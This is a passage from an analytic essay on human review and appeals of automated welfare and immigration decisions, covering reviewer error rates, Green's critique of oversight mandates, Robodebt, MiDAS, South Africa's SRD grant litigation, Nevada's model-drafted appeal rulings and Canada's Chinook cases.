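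The second official also makes mistakes. Suppose she is right 95% of the time and decides 1,000 of the agency's refusals, of which 100 are wrong. She will judge 95 of those to be wrong, but also 45 of the 900 sound ones, so the software will appear wrong in 14% of cases instead of 10%. If Office A's reviewers make their mistakes independently of hers, they will have reversed about 29 of the 140 refusals she judged wrong. Their detection rate will look like 21% when it is really 30%. A third person, preferably someone who can phone the claimant, therefore needs to examine the disagreements.

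Time logs are more useful if they also record which documents a reviewer opened. If reviewers opened the payslip in only a quarter of the refusals based on earnings, they probably caught no more than about a quarter of the earnings errors, unless something on the screen showed them which cases to check. Logs are also cheap and cover every case, so an agency can use them to decide where to plant errors.

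Agencies should also test whether reviewers treat different groups of claimants alike. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Green (2022) recommends that agencies track overrides to check for racial disparities. A disparity is a useful warning sign, but override rates can differ even when reviewers treat groups equally. If 5% of the software's refusals are wrong in one group and 15% in another, reviewers who treat both groups as Office A does will override 3.4% of refusals in the first and 6.2% in the second.

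The agency should compare detection and false-override rates instead. With 81 planted errors in each group, it could measure a gap between detection rates of 40% and 20% to within about 14 percentage points, which is enough to show that a gap exists but not to estimate its size precisely. To keep the comparison fair, the two files in each planted pair should contain the same error and differ only in the details that suggest the claimant's group.

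### Deciding what the right answer was

Each of these tests needs a correct answer to compare with the reviewer's. If a formula sets the payment, someone can recalculate it from checked facts. But if the rule excuses a missed appointment for "good cause", two experienced officials may reasonably disagree about the answer.

One solution is to have a panel of experienced people decide each case independently, using the full file. The agency can then plant only the cases on which they all agreed. This test is fair but easy, because it leaves out the doubtful cases. For those, it makes more sense to report how often reviewers agree with the panel than to treat a three-to-two majority as the correct answer. If panel members agree with each other only 75% of the time, the agency shouldn't expect reviewers to agree with them 90% of the time.

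The panel can also be unanimously wrong. If the agency has misread the statute, officials who learned its version of the rule will mark the resulting unlawful refusals as correct. At least one member should therefore come from outside the agency, such as a welfare rights lawyer. Tribunal decisions provide another outside standard, but only for cases that were appealed.

Another solution is to test whether the reviewer noticed a fact instead of whether she reached the right result. For instance, a test could leave a threat out of the summary of an asylum claim and check whether she finds it in the case file. But this measures only part of her job, since she may find the fact and then give it too little weight.

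Waiting to see what happens is seldom a solution, because, as VioGén shows, the decision can change the outcome it is meant to predict.

### Green's case against relying on oversight

Few governments require tests of this kind. Ben Green, then at the University of Michigan, examined 41 laws, proposals and guidance documents on human oversight of government algorithms. Twenty restrict "solely" automated decisions, 14 stress human discretion and seven call for "meaningful" human input. None requires an agency to test how people and the algorithm work together before using the system.

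Green first objects that people can't do what these policies require. He cites the experiments on automation bias, along with evidence from policing and the courts. London police using live facial recognition judged its matches correct three times as often as they were. American judges often overrode recommendations to release defendants before trial, and were often harsher to Black defendants than to white defendants with the same risk score.

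A judge who detains someone against the software's advice hasn't necessarily made a mistake, because she must consider things that a risk score omits. It is more troubling when judges treat people with the same score differently, but we would still have to compare the cases to know whether those decisions were wrong. Green also acknowledges that child welfare screeners in Allegheny County overrode many faulty scores, so the evidence is mixed. But he has a good explanation for why reviewers rarely succeed. Agencies adopt an algorithm because it predicts better than their staff do, then ask the same staff to judge when its predictions are wrong.

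Green's second objection is that oversight makes bad algorithms look acceptable. The Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to use a risk score called COMPAS in sentencing, as long as they kept their discretion. It upheld one man's sentence, reasoning that the judge would have imposed it without the score. Green points out that a score can improve sentencing only if it changes some decisions, so one that changes none is useless.

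The error formula supports his view when the software is very poor. Detroit's police chief admitted that his force's facial recognition was wrong 96% of the time. If detectives rejected 90% of the wrong matches and none of the right ones, they would accept about ten wrong matches and four right ones out of every 100, so roughly 70% of the people they investigated would be the wrong people. Even excellent reviewers can't make such a system reliable, and their presence may help keep it in use.

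Green proposes requiring agencies to prove that oversight works before they rely on it. An agency would first publish a written case that the algorithm suits the decision and is trustworthy. It would also need experimental evidence for any role it gives reviewers, initially from tests on members of the public and then from tests on the officials who would use the system. The public or an elected body would have to approve the plan, and monitoring would continue afterwards. Cambridge, Massachusetts, already requires its departments to get the city council's approval before using surveillance technology.

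### Replies to Green

His proposal rightly puts the burden of proof on the agency, which holds the files and can plant the errors. But laboratory experiments may be the wrong kind of proof. *How Context Matters*, a study of the Polish profiling tool, found that policy, organisation, professional norms and technology all shaped how well front-line staff could oversee it. In a laboratory, clerks would have had no queue and no supervisor to fear, and might have overridden the tool far more often. A trial in a working office would be more convincing, with the software's decisions held back until the results are in.

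The same finding weakens the claim that people are unable to oversee algorithms, because some of the failure in Poland came from conditions that managers could have changed. Green accepts that better design might help but says how much is an open question, so the disagreement is partly about how hopeful to be.

It is also unclear what should happen if oversight fails the test. Green would by default leave highly discretionary decisions to people. But unaided officials can be badly inconsistent, and they don't have to prove their accuracy first. A fair test would give the same cases to the software alone, officials alone and officials with the software. If officials do worst on their own, returning the decisions to them would not protect the people affected.

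*Humans in the Loop* (Crootof, Kaminski and Price, 2023) reports that 93% of the fraud findings from Michigan's unemployment system were wrong when no human took part, compared with 44% when one did. If both sets of accusations had started out equally bad, reviewers must have cleared about 94% of the innocent people, even if they never cleared a guilty one. That would be an extraordinary detection rate for officials who still got 44% of their findings wrong. The two sets of cases probably differed to begin with, so the figures can't measure what the reviewers added.

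Crootof and colleagues point out that a human may be involved for reasons other than accuracy. They list nine roles: correcting errors, keeping a system going when it breaks down, giving reasons, protecting the dignity of the person affected, taking responsibility, slowing a process down, connecting the system with its users, keeping a job that would otherwise disappear, and merely showing that somebody has done something. Reviewers who catch 3% of errors have failed at correcting errors, but they might still be worth keeping for another role.

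This is less of a defence of existing policies than it may sound. Crootof and her colleagues also criticise lawmakers for adding a human without deciding what the human is for, and they suspect that many reviewers are there only for show. Without a stated role, nobody can tell whether the reviewer is succeeding. Several of the other roles can be tested too:

| Role | A possible test |
|---|---|
| Giving reasons | Do the reviewer's reasons match the facts and rules that determined the result? |
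| Protecting dignity | Could the claimant speak to someone who listened and was able to act? |
| Taking responsibility | Did the person who signed have the power, information and time to decide otherwise? |
| Handling breakdowns | How long do staff take to stop the software in a drill, and can they pay people by hand? |

The role of giving reasons also lends some support to Green's second objection. Crootof and her colleagues cite a 2021 study in which people saw legal decisions as less legitimate the more AI was involved, and note that a human could make a decision appear more legitimate even if the reasons given were inaccurate. A claimant who gets a courteous explanation from an official may be less likely to challenge a refusal, even if the explanation only restates the software's mistake.

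## Appealing automated welfare decisions

If the hypothetical agency reviews its refusals as well as Office A does, it still sends out 1,400 wrongful refusals. Correcting them then depends mostly on whether the people refused appeal. If 10% of the 1,400 appeal and 80% of those appeals succeed, the tribunal corrects 112 refusals and 1,288 stand.

More appeals would help more than a better tribunal, and tracing a shared fault would help most:

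| Change | Wrongful refusals corrected | Wrongful refusals that stand |
|---|---|---|
| None | 112 | 1,288 |
| Every deserving appeal succeeds | 140 | 1,260 |
| Twice as many people appeal | 224 | 1,176 |
| The agency traces half of the errors to one fault and reopens those cases | 756 | 644 |

The last row shows what happens if the fault caused 700 of the errors and half of the successful appeals. The agency reads the rulings, finds the fault and corrects all 700 refusals, while the tribunal corrects another 56 refusals that had other causes. For people who never appeal, how the agency responds to losing appeals matters more than the quality of the hearing.

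The overturn rate is a poor guide to how many wrong refusals the tribunal corrects. The agency also issues 17,640 correct refusals. If 2% of the people who receive them appeal and lose, the tribunal decides 493 appeals and allows 112, an overturn rate of 23%. If advice centres dissuade most of these people from appealing, so that only 88 do, the rate rises to 49%, although the tribunal still corrects the same 112 refusals.

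### Why people don't appeal

Cowan and Halliday (2003), in *The Appeal of Internal Review*, studied homeless people in England who had the right to a review of a refusal but mostly didn't ask for one. Some didn't know about the right. Others doubted that the reviewer would be independent, or were too worn out by the first application to start again. Some thought the official had simply applied the rules, so there was nothing to argue about. Software may well strengthen that last belief, since a computer seems even less likely than an official to misapply a rule.

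Researchers call such obstacles administrative burdens. Carney explains that the term originally covered the effort of learning about a programme and complying with it, along with the psychological strain, and that later work added the effort of getting an error corrected. These burdens tend to fall hardest on people with the least money and experience of bureaucracy. Carney adds that studies have found these burdens in Australian social security but haven't yet shown that they affect access to appeals there, so their size is uncertain.

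Several moderate obstacles can combine to produce a low appeal rate. Suppose 60% of the people wrongly refused suspect a mistake, half of those think an appeal is worth trying, and a third of those send the right form in time. That leaves 10%. If the agency requires an internal review first, and half of the people who lose at that stage give up, at most 5% reach the tribunal.

### Deadlines, delays and payment

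A claimant can appeal only if a decision has been made. British law avoids the difficulty in *Pintarich* because a 1998 statute expressly lets computers make social security decisions. According to Counsel, a magazine for barristers, the statute presumes that a human is responsible for the computer, and claimants are entitled to a written explanation of any decision they can appeal.

Appeal deadlines protect agencies from disputes about old facts, but they work badly for hidden errors. A claimant can find a mistyped payslip within a month of being refused, but not a coding error that nobody discovers until two years later. An agency that discovers such an error should reopen the affected cases itself, or at least accept late appeals from the people concerned.

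Agencies often miss their own deadlines for deciding appeals. New York's regulations give the state 60 days to decide appeals about food assistance and 90 days for cash assistance. By the end of May 2024, more than 53,000 appeals were overdue, including 2,084 that had been pending for three years or longer, according to *New Court Ruling is a Victory for People Who Receive SNAP* (2026) by NCLEJ, one of the two legal groups that sued the state. The lawsuit concerned decisions by county welfare departments, not software in particular, but people refused benefits by an automated system also need their appeals to be heard.

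A long wait can also harm people who keep their payments. *Goldberg* required a hearing before welfare stopped, and many American claimants can keep receiving benefits until their hearing. If they lose, they may have to repay the money, and the longer they wait, the more they may owe. One of the New York plaintiffs waited more than 16 months and ended up owing over $8,000. NCLEJ says she would have owed less than a quarter of that if the state had decided on time.

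In a ruling that NCLEJ announced on 5 January 2026, Justice Sara McGinty found that the state had exceeded its time limits and violated due process. She ordered it to hold timely hearings, explain the risk of continued payments and limit what it collects for the period after each deadline. That limit gives the state a financial reason to decide appeals promptly. A fair rule would bar the agency from recovering anything for delay it caused.

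In 2023 and early 2024, only 14.2% of the state's hearings found the original decision correct. NCLEJ infers that most people in the queue were eligible. The figure doesn't quite support that, because a hearing may end without either upholding the decision or finding that the person qualifies. Still, the rate was low enough that the state should have been asking why counties lost so often.

### Robodebt and the burden of proof

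When records are missing, the burden of proof often determines who wins. Someone who applies for a benefit usually has to show that she qualifies, which is reasonable because she knows her own circumstances best. But an agency that says she owes it money should have to prove the debt. If neither side can find a payslip from six years ago, she should keep the money. Australia's Robodebt scheme instead put the burden on recipients to disprove the debts.

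Under Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran from 2015 to 2019, software compared the annual earnings that employers had reported to the tax office with the fortnightly earnings that people had reported to Centrelink, the welfare agency. Staff had previously investigated any discrepancies, but under Robodebt people received a letter telling them to explain the discrepancy themselves, usually online. If they didn't reply or couldn't produce old payslips, the software spread their earnings evenly over the period their employer had given, often the whole year, and calculated a debt from the average.

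Suppose a benefit pays A$600 a fortnight less half of any earnings. A woman earns A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year and claims nothing. She then loses her job, earns nothing for 13 fortnights and correctly receives A$7,800. Her earnings average A$1,000 a fortnight over the year, which would have entitled her to only A$100 a fortnight while she was out of work, or A$1,300 in total. The software therefore bills her for A$6,500, although she owes nothing.

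Averaging gives the right answer for someone with steady pay, but people often claim benefits because their pay isn't steady. Carney points out that the departments already held data contradicting the assumption of stable incomes. He identifies three legal faults: using averages instead of actual fortnightly income, reversing the burden of proof, and not applying the correct standard of proof. An average isn't evidence of what someone earned in a particular fortnight, so a person's failure to disprove a debt didn't show that they owed it.

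### How Robodebt survived its defeats

People who appealed to the Administrative Appeals Tribunal could win. Carney, who sat on the tribunal, ruled in 2017 that averaging alone couldn't establish a debt. The department didn't appeal against such rulings. It dealt with the individual's debt but kept sending the same kind of demand to other people.

An appeal by the department would have gone to a higher level of the tribunal, which published its decisions. First-level decisions in social security cases weren't public, so a claimant with an identical debt had little chance of learning that someone else had already won. Those decisions also didn't bind the department in other cases. Carney, who is not a neutral observer, says that the government "gamed" merits review to avoid accountability, but it had a clear incentive to do so. If the invented agency pays A$3,000 to each of its 112 successful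 appellants, it spends A$336,000, whereas a binding ruling that applied to all 1,400 people could cost it A$4.2 million.

Other checks failed too. Carney says the ombudsman didn't examine whether the scheme was legal, and parliamentary committees lacked the staff and expert submissions needed to find the flaw. Ministers deflected the #NotMyDebt social media campaign.

Suing did not guarantee a ruling either. Madeleine Masterton, a nurse, sued in early 2019, and the government then recalculated her debt as zero, so the court no longer needed to rule on it. In Deanna Amato's case, the government had taken her tax refund to pay an alleged debt, but on 27 November 2019 it agreed to Federal Court orders declaring the debt demand invalid. The orders applied only to her debt, but their reasoning undermined every other debt calculated in the same way.

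It took more than three years to end the scheme. Carney contrasts this with *Green v Daniels* (1977), in which Australia's highest court ruled within months on the refusal of unemployment payments to school leavers over the summer. Most of Australia's modern system for challenging officials came after that case, which suggests that more avenues of review do not necessarily mean better protection.

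By then the government had raised 794,000 unfounded debts, and it eventually had to repay or write off A$1.751 billion. It also settled a class action for A$112 million in compensation, which the Federal Court approved in 2021. Claimants later challenged that sum as inadequate, relying on evidence from a royal commission. On 23 June 2026, the court approved a further A$475 million. Carney puts the total cost of the affair at about A$2.4 billion.

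### The royal commission on automation

The royal commission, a public inquiry led by the former judge Catherine Holmes, reported in July 2023. It called Robodebt "a crude and cruel mechanism" and found that removing people from the process had been a key factor in the harm. Carney thinks it was a stretch to call Robodebt automated decision-making, because the government had mainly taken an existing data match and withdrawn the human investigation. The old process was useful because officials found out what someone had earned. An official who approved averaged debts by hand would have produced the same false results as Robodebt.

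Holmes recommended a legal framework for automated government decisions, with a clear route to review and plain-language information about how the process works. She also wanted agencies to make their business rules and algorithms available to independent experts, and a body with the power to monitor and audit such systems. For the tribunal, she recommended publishing first-level social security decisions and identifying rulings with wider legal or policy significance, which would make it harder for the department to lose cases out of public view, as it had before.

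Carney thinks the guarantees of transparency are still inadequate after the reforms that followed Robodebt. He tests those reforms by imagining a scheme with all of Robodebt's features except its illegality, such as one with a mathematical error. The courts ended Robodebt on a point of law, but they might have no legal ground for ending the imagined scheme. Claimants would have to discover that software was involved and win their individual appeals, and the government would have to apply those results to everyone else despite losing the savings. Carney doubts that the older system would have stopped such a scheme without a change of government.

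### MiDAS and the 93% figure

In October 2013, Michigan introduced the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS) to handle unemployment insurance. It treated any discrepancy in a claim as possible fraud and gave people ten days to respond. Like Robodebt, it averaged people's income instead of looking at individual pay periods. More than 40,000 people were accused of fraud within about two years, according to Michigan Advance's *Michigan’s use of AI to process SNAP applications draws concerns* (2026). The agency demanded roughly five times what it had paid them.

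A later review of 22,000 of these cases found that 93% involved no fraud. Michigan Advance credits the review to the state's Auditor General, while other accounts attribute it to the unemployment agency. The 93% measures only the share of reviewed fraud findings that were wrong, though it is often called MiDAS's error rate. It doesn't count the honest claimants the system didn't accuse or the frauds it missed.

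Because fraud is rare, a system that classifies most claimants correctly can still make mostly false accusations. Suppose that 100 of 10,000 claimants are fraudulent. A system that catches 90 of them and wrongly accuses 12% of the honest ones will make 1,278 accusations, of which 1,188, or 93%, are false. It will still have classified about 88% of all claimants correctly, and an agency could truthfully quote that figure alone. Michele Gilman, a law professor at the University of Baltimore, also points out that rare fraud leaves programmers with little data for building an accurate detector.

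The same article quotes Gilman's objection that people could get a human to look at their case only by appealing to an administrative law judge, but nobody could explain how MiDAS had reached its finding. This made the hearing much less useful, because a claimant can't answer an accusation of "fraud" without specifics, such as which week's wages she is supposed to have hidden. Jennifer Lord, a lawyer who represented people falsely accused, adds that some claimants have no computer or can't meet tight deadlines.

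The system also sent many of its questions to online accounts that people had stopped checking once their benefits ended. Some people first learned of the accusation when the state took their wages or tax refunds, long after the deadline to appeal. In *Bauserman v. Unemployment Insurance Agency*, a class action in state court, the agency argued that the claimants had also sued too late. Michigan's Supreme Court held in 2019 that the time limit for suing began when the state took their money, not when it issued the fraud finding. In 2022 the court ruled 4–3 that the claimants could seek damages for a violation of the state constitution.

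The state settled for $20 million that October, nine years after MiDAS began. *Bauserman* gave people a remedy that an ordinary appeal couldn't, since cancelling a fraud finding doesn't compensate someone who lost her home in the meantime. But a settlement is slow and leaves no court ruling on what a fair process would have been.

### Michigan's food-assistance cases

Michigan now uses AI to check cases in the federal Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program (SNAP). A state official told legislators in March 2026 that a new tool, which runs on Google's Vertex AI, would scan every case before the state pays and flag those most likely to contain errors. Staff could previously check only a small number by hand. The department says that staff still make every decision and the tool only flags discrepancies, which is an important difference from MiDAS.

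The incentive behind the tool is more worrying than the tool itself. A 2025 federal law bases each state's share of SNAP benefit costs on its payment error rate. Michigan Advance, citing the Brookings Institution, reports that wrongly rejecting an applicant doesn't count toward that rate. If the tool helps staff stop 100 overpayments but also leads them to refuse 100 eligible families, the state's error rate will fall.

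The measure also doesn't track fraud, although the official told legislators that the tool would target the cases "most likely for fraud". MiDAS went wrong by labelling honest mistakes as fraud. Michigan could guard against this by counting wrongful refusals itself and publishing how often staff follow and reject the tool's flags. Gilman wants to know how thoroughly the state tested the tool, but the department's published answers concern data security and staff responsibility more than accuracy.

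### South Africa's ban on new evidence

The Social Relief of Distress grant, which South Africa introduced in May 2020, pays R370 a month to adults with little or no income. Software checks each applicant against government databases and bank records. Lawyers writing in the Daily Maverick describe how the bank check can fail an unemployed woman who collects money from relatives to pay for her aunt's funeral. She applies for the grant a week later, and the system refuses her because her account has received funds, without anyone asking what the money was for.

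She could appeal to an independent tribunal within 90 days, but only online, and the regulations barred her from submitting evidence she hadn't provided with her application. The application form gave her no way to attach a funeral invoice, so the tribunal could not learn the one fact that would have changed the result. According to Briefly News' *SASSA Confirms SRD Grant Payment Dates for November and Extension Until 2028*, people also need to file a separate appeal for each month they are rejected.

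*SRD grant battle reaches Supreme Court of Appeal* (Roberts, 2026) reports a claim by the groups challenging the system that 99% of appeals fail. This figure is very weak evidence that the original decisions were correct, because the appeal repeats the same checks (allAfrica, *South Africa*, 2026), and checking the same bank balance again will nearly always give the same answer.

The groups also cited a 33% error rate in the database checks. The High Court judgment in *Institute for Economic Justice and Another v Minister of Social Development* (Twala, 2025) includes an earlier estimate. Researchers reported in 2021 that the state's employment data was more than a year old, so the checks might be wrongly rejecting 4.5 million of 13 million eligible people. They projected this figure from the old data and job turnover and did not count actual wrongful refusals.

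Grant approvals fell from 10.9 million to 5.6 million between March and April 2022, when new regulations made applications online-only. Wits University's *Governments shouldn’t rely on AI to decide who gets a social grant* (2026) attributes the decline to the digital process. But the same regulations cut the income limit from R595 to R350 a month, so the digital process can't account for all of it.

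### The High Court ruling and the government's appeal

In court, the government conceded that the appeal process was too narrow, but argued that a wider one, open to new evidence, would correct the automated checks' mistakes. Judge Leonard Twala rejected this defence of the application process because people would wait too long for a correction. A simple calculation supports his conclusion. If 10% of 4.5 million wrongly rejected people appealed and 80% of them won, a tribunal would have to hear 450,000 appeals, and more than 4.1 million wrongful refusals would still stand.

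Twala accepted that a programme this large needs safeguards against fraud, but he ruled that they can't serve to keep eligible people out in order to save money. On 23 January 2025, he ordered several changes:

- Officials must accept applications at their offices as well as online.
- Income means regular money from work, business or investments, so a one-off funeral collection doesn't count.
- The regulations that authorise the bank and database checks are invalid.
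- People may submit new evidence on appeal.

He made the last change by deleting the word "not" from the regulation. But his order kept the separate rule that people must appeal online, which the groups hadn't asked him to change. A woman without a smartphone could therefore apply in person with an official's help, but would have to go online to challenge a refusal.

The ruling has so far changed little in practice. The High Court gave the government permission to appeal in March 2025 (Damons, *Treasury and SASSA granted leave to appeal ruling on SRD grant*, 2025). The groups complain that the government appealed instead of fixing the system, and say that online-only applications shut out about 14% of eligible people (SABC News, *SRD grant legal battle heads to Supreme Court of Appeal*, 2026).

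The Supreme Court of Appeal heard the case on 25 August 2026. Damons (2026), in *South Africa*, reports that the Treasury warned that complying with the High Court's order could cost up to R139 billion a year, while judges questioned whether people too poor to buy a phone should have to apply online. The Treasury's estimate is for a larger grant programme, since the order also requires plans to raise the grant and the income limit, and doesn't measure the cost of considering evidence such as a funeral invoice on appeal.

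The Global Center on AI Governance, a research group, added an argument from data protection law. South Africa's Protection of Personal Information Act limits purely automated decisions, and the group says the Act guarantees people human intervention and a clear explanation. If the court accepts this, claimants could have a person review a refusal without waiting for a tribunal. *Decision on basic income support delayed until court ruling on SRD grant* (Damons, 2026) reports that the court reserved judgment and had not ruled by 25 November. About eight million people were receiving the grant at the time.

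### When appeal judges uphold a harsh rule

An appeal may fail despite new evidence and an independent judge if the judge accepts the agency's reading of the law. In the Dutch childcare benefits affair, the tax authority reclaimed a family's entire benefit for the year if the parents couldn't prove that they had paid their full share of the childcare costs. Suppose the state contributed €12,000 and the parents' share was €3,000. If the parents could document only €2,900 of their share, they could have to repay all €12,000.

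For years, the country's highest administrative court, part of the Council of State, upheld this approach because it read the law as leaving no room for a smaller repayment. In October 2019 it reversed its position and held that the authority could take proportionality into account, although Parliament had not changed the relevant provision. Parents who had lost earlier appeals had therefore lost under an interpretation that the court later abandoned.

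The judges who heard those appeals were human, could examine the facts and were independent of the tax authority. Their rulings also made the harsh rule look settled, which probably discouraged other parents and their lawyers from challenging it. Carney observes that tribunals, courts and public consultation on new rules have all failed at times as responses to automated welfare decisions around the world. An appeal body should at least look for patterns across cases. If parents keep losing thousands of euros over trivial amounts, the judges have reason to reconsider the rule, even if each ruling seems to follow from the previous one.

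### What reaches the courts

In *How Do Algorithmic Decision‐Making Systems Used in Public Benefits Determinations Fail?*, Gules-Guctas examined 71 American court dockets from lawsuits about algorithms used in disability, unemployment and food-assistance programmes. She found that results departed from the law when turning legal requirements into code went wrong because of flawed data, poor design choices or the limits of the system itself. Idaho's budget tool had both flawed data and poor design choices, and Arkansas's miscoded conditions are another example of poor design.

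These causes help explain why individual appeals correct so little. A judge can award one claimant more hours of care without finding the coding error that led to the refusal, and may lack the expertise to find it. Gules-Guctas recommends coordinated legal, organisational and technical oversight instead of troubleshooting after the event. But her sample of lawsuits can't be used to estimate how common each fault is, because people sue only if they notice an error, find out that an algorithm was involved and can get a lawyer.

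An agency can learn more from appeals against its decisions. It should record why it lost each case, search for other cases with the same fault and tell the tribunal what it found. In Australia's aged-care system, for example, each decision that reviewers changed may point to a fault in the algorithm. If an agency thinks a ruling is wrong, it should challenge the ruling openly. Otherwise it should apply the ruling to everyone in the same position.

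### Rulings drafted by a language model

Nevada plans to have a language model draft unemployment appeal rulings, which would put software into the part of the process that is supposed to be independent of it. A good argument for the plan is that it could reduce delays, which cause hardship, as in New York. Writing a ruling can take longer than holding the hearing. If a referee spends three hours on a ruling but could check a sound draft in 30 minutes, she could finish six times as many rulings in the same working day.

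But the referee is also meant to catch the agency's mistakes, and a draft ruling exposes her to the same anchoring and omission errors as any other reviewer. Suppose a claimant testifies that she left her job because her employer had stopped paying her. If the draft says only that she resigned, the ruling may read well and deny her benefits. Because the referee heard the testimony, she is better placed to notice the omission than an official who sees only a file, but her memory will be less reliable if she signs the draft two weeks and 40 hearings later.

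A mistake at this stage is also harder to correct, because American courts that review benefit rulings generally accept the referee's findings of fact if there is enough evidence to support them. A court could easily correct a citation to the wrong statute, one of the faults that appeared in Nevada's tests. But it would be much less likely to overturn a finding that the claimant simply resigned, even if a language model had written it and the referee had read it in a hurry.

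The state could reduce the risk by having referees record their findings of fact and the result at the end of each hearing, before the software produces anything. The model would then turn those findings into a readable ruling and suggest the relevant law. This would save less time than having the model read the whole record, but the referee would still decide the appeal. The agency should also tell both parties that software drafted the ruling. It should keep the original draft so that someone who appeals again can see what the referee changed.

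## Challenging automated immigration decisions

A welfare tribunal can replace a wrongful refusal with an award, but many people refused a visa can't appeal to a tribunal. In Britain, most people refused a visit visa can't appeal on the merits and can only apply again or seek judicial review. In Canada, refused applicants need the Federal Court's permission even for judicial review. American courts generally won't examine a consular officer's decision to refuse a visa.

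Asylum seekers tend to have better rights. Someone who loses an asylum claim in Britain can normally appeal to an independent tribunal. But more than 80,000 people were waiting for asylum appeals at the end of 2025, according to *UK*, a briefing from ECRE, a European network of refugee organisations. American asylum judges also differ widely in their decisions, which suggests that the result may depend on who hears the case.

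Distance and detention make these rights harder to use. An applicant in Lagos can't visit the office that refused her, and a detained migrant may have to prepare his case over a shared telephone. Governments can also withhold information if they think disclosing it would harm security or immigration control. The applicant usually bears the burden of proof too. A would-be visitor must satisfy an official that she will leave after her visit, and if the official refuses her, nobody finds out whether she would have left.

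Immigration departments mostly use software to sort, summarise or recommend, and they maintain that officials make the decisions. Anyone challenging a decision therefore has to show how the software affected it, even though an official formally made it.

### How sorting changes results

British officials processed over 1.29 million visit visa applications in the first nine months of 2022, EIN reports. No office can examine that many files with equal care, so it is reasonable to examine some more closely. But closer examination leads to more refusals, both correct and mistaken.

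Suppose two nationalities each have 1,000 applicants, 100 of whom don't qualify. Software marks the first group as high risk. Officials read those files sceptically, catching 90% of the unqualified applicants but refusing 5% of the qualified ones. They read the second group's files quickly, catching 30% of the unqualified applicants and refusing 1% of the qualified ones.

| | Marked high risk | Marked low risk |
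|---|---|---|
| Correct refusals | 90 | 30 |
| Wrongful refusals | 45 | 9 |
| Total refusals | 135 | 39 |

Reading applications sceptically leads to the refusal of 60 more people who don't qualify, as intended, but also of 36 more who do. If the department then uses refusal rates to decide which nationalities are risky, the group read sceptically will look more than three times as risky as the other, although the two groups are identical, and the department will sort next year's applications the same way.

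### The British streaming tool

The Home Office's visa streaming tool, in use since at least 2015, based its red, amber and green ratings partly on nationality. The Joint Council for the Welfare of Immigrants (JCWI), a British charity, complained of "a feedback loop" in which past enforcement and visa statistics kept the same countries on a list of suspect nationalities, according to Civil Service World's *Home Office halts use of visa algorithm after legal challenge*. Monckton Chambers, whose barristers represented JCWI, says in *Nikolaus Grubeck and Ciar McAndrew act for JCWI in successful challenge* that people from those countries waited longer and met more scepticism, and that their applications were much more likely to fail.

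David Bolt, then the borders inspector, had warned about the tool in 2017. Smith Stone Walters' *Visa applicants at risk of 'bias'* reports his fear that it could become "a de facto decision-making tool", because busy staff might dismiss information that contradicted the rating. A higher refusal rate for red applications wouldn't prove that this had happened, because careful officials would also refuse more of them if the ratings had some predictive value. The Home Office could have tested whether the ratings swayed officials by having them decide a sample of files with the ratings hidden.

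JCWI sought judicial review with support from Foxglove, a legal non-profit. It argued that the tool was irrational and discriminated in breach of the Equality Act 2010, according to UK Human Rights Blog's *Government Scraps Immigration “Streaming Tool” before Judicial Review* (2020). British law lets ministers authorise some differences in treatment by nationality in immigration, so showing that the tool used nationality wouldn't necessarily have won JCWI the case.

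No court ruled on the challenge. On 3 August 2020, government lawyers wrote to Foxglove saying that the Home Office would stop using the tool pending a redesign. The department presented this as part of a review already under way (Euronews, *UK to stop using racist visa algorithm after legal challenge*, 2020) and didn't accept the charity's allegations.

The tool's withdrawal changed how the Home Office treated every later applicant, which a successful challenge to one refusal would not have done. But it set no precedent on when an immigration department may rate people by nationality, and it didn't by itself reopen any earlier refusal. ICIBI's *An inspection of visit visa operations December 2022 to January 2023* examined the tool's replacement, a routing system that still affects how much scrutiny each application receives.

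### Chinook in the Canadian courts

Canadian judges have ruled on processing software much more often. Immigration, Refugees and Citizenship Canada (IRCC), the federal immigration department, has used software called Chinook since 2018 to process applications for visitor visas, study permits and work permits. Karas and Asadi (2026), in *Chinook and the limits of automation in Canadian immigration decision-making*, explain that Chinook runs in Microsoft Excel, displays information from the department's main case system in a more convenient form and helps officers prepare reasons. IRCC says Chinook doesn't use AI, make decisions or recommend them.

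A spreadsheet can still affect a decision, because an officer who sees an applicant's age, course and savings in a single row may never open the letter explaining why she chose the course. If the officer then builds the reasons from stock phrases, no one can tell from the refusal whether he read the letter.

IRCC also has machine learning tools, which are separate from Chinook and fall under Canada's directive on automated decisions. Digital Watch's *Canada’s IRCC sets AI strategy for immigration services* says that since 2018 these tools have helped the department triage applications, partly by picking out simple, low-risk files for faster review. Applicants whose files aren't picked out wait longer, even if officers decide every case.

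Officers record the decision and the reasons in the main case system, but IRCC has not kept the working spreadsheet, which can contain an officer's notes and risk indicators. So an applicant who suspects that a risk indicator biased the officer against her usually can't prove it.

The leading case is *Haghshenas v. Canada* (2023 FC 464). A man who was refused a work permit argued that the decision relied on AI in the form of Chinook. Justice Brown found that an officer had made the decision. In passages quoted in CILA's *Federal Court of Canada jurisprudence on the use of assisted decision making*, he held that the use of AI was therefore "irrelevant", because the court had to decide only whether the process was fair and the decision reasonable. He said that holding otherwise would "elevate process over substance".

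He was surely right that a well-reasoned refusal doesn't become unlawful because a spreadsheet was used to produce it. But the way a decision is made can affect its substance in ways that a court can't see. A judge can compare the application with the reasons, but can't tell from either whether a risk flag made the officer sceptical before she had read anything.

In *Raja v. Canada* (2023 FC 719), Justice Ahmed rejected a similar challenge because the applicant had no evidence that Chinook had deprived him of a fair hearing or made the officer overlook a key consideration. In a later case, described in Mondaq's *How to challenge a legal decision made with AI*, members of a family had received largely identical refusals. The court found the similarity unsurprising because the relatives had relied on the same documents, and it dismissed the complaint about Chinook as speculation. Courts ordinarily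 expect claimants to prove their allegations, which is hard to do when the department controls the software and deletes the spreadsheet.

Applicants have done much better by challenging the officer's reasons. In *Safarian* (2023 FC 775), the officer's notes were mostly boilerplate that seemed to come from Chinook. Justice Grammond accepted that officers may use standard wording, but set the refusal aside because the reasons were illogical. In *Khosravi* (2023 FC 805), he found that the officer hadn't properly considered a detailed study plan. He warned that a refusal may be unreasonable if a tool shows the officer only part of the application, though he didn't find that Chinook had caused the mistake in this case.

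*Mehrara* (2024 FC 1554) involved missing records. An Iranian woman had a place on a master's course in global management, but the officer doubted that the course made sense for her, despite detailed evidence about her education, work and business plans. The Federal Court set aside the refusals for her and her son as unreasonable, but found that Chinook had neither made the process unfair nor restricted the officer's discretion. Justice Battista held that he didn't need the Chinook material because he could see the fault in the decision by comparing her evidence with the officer's reasons.

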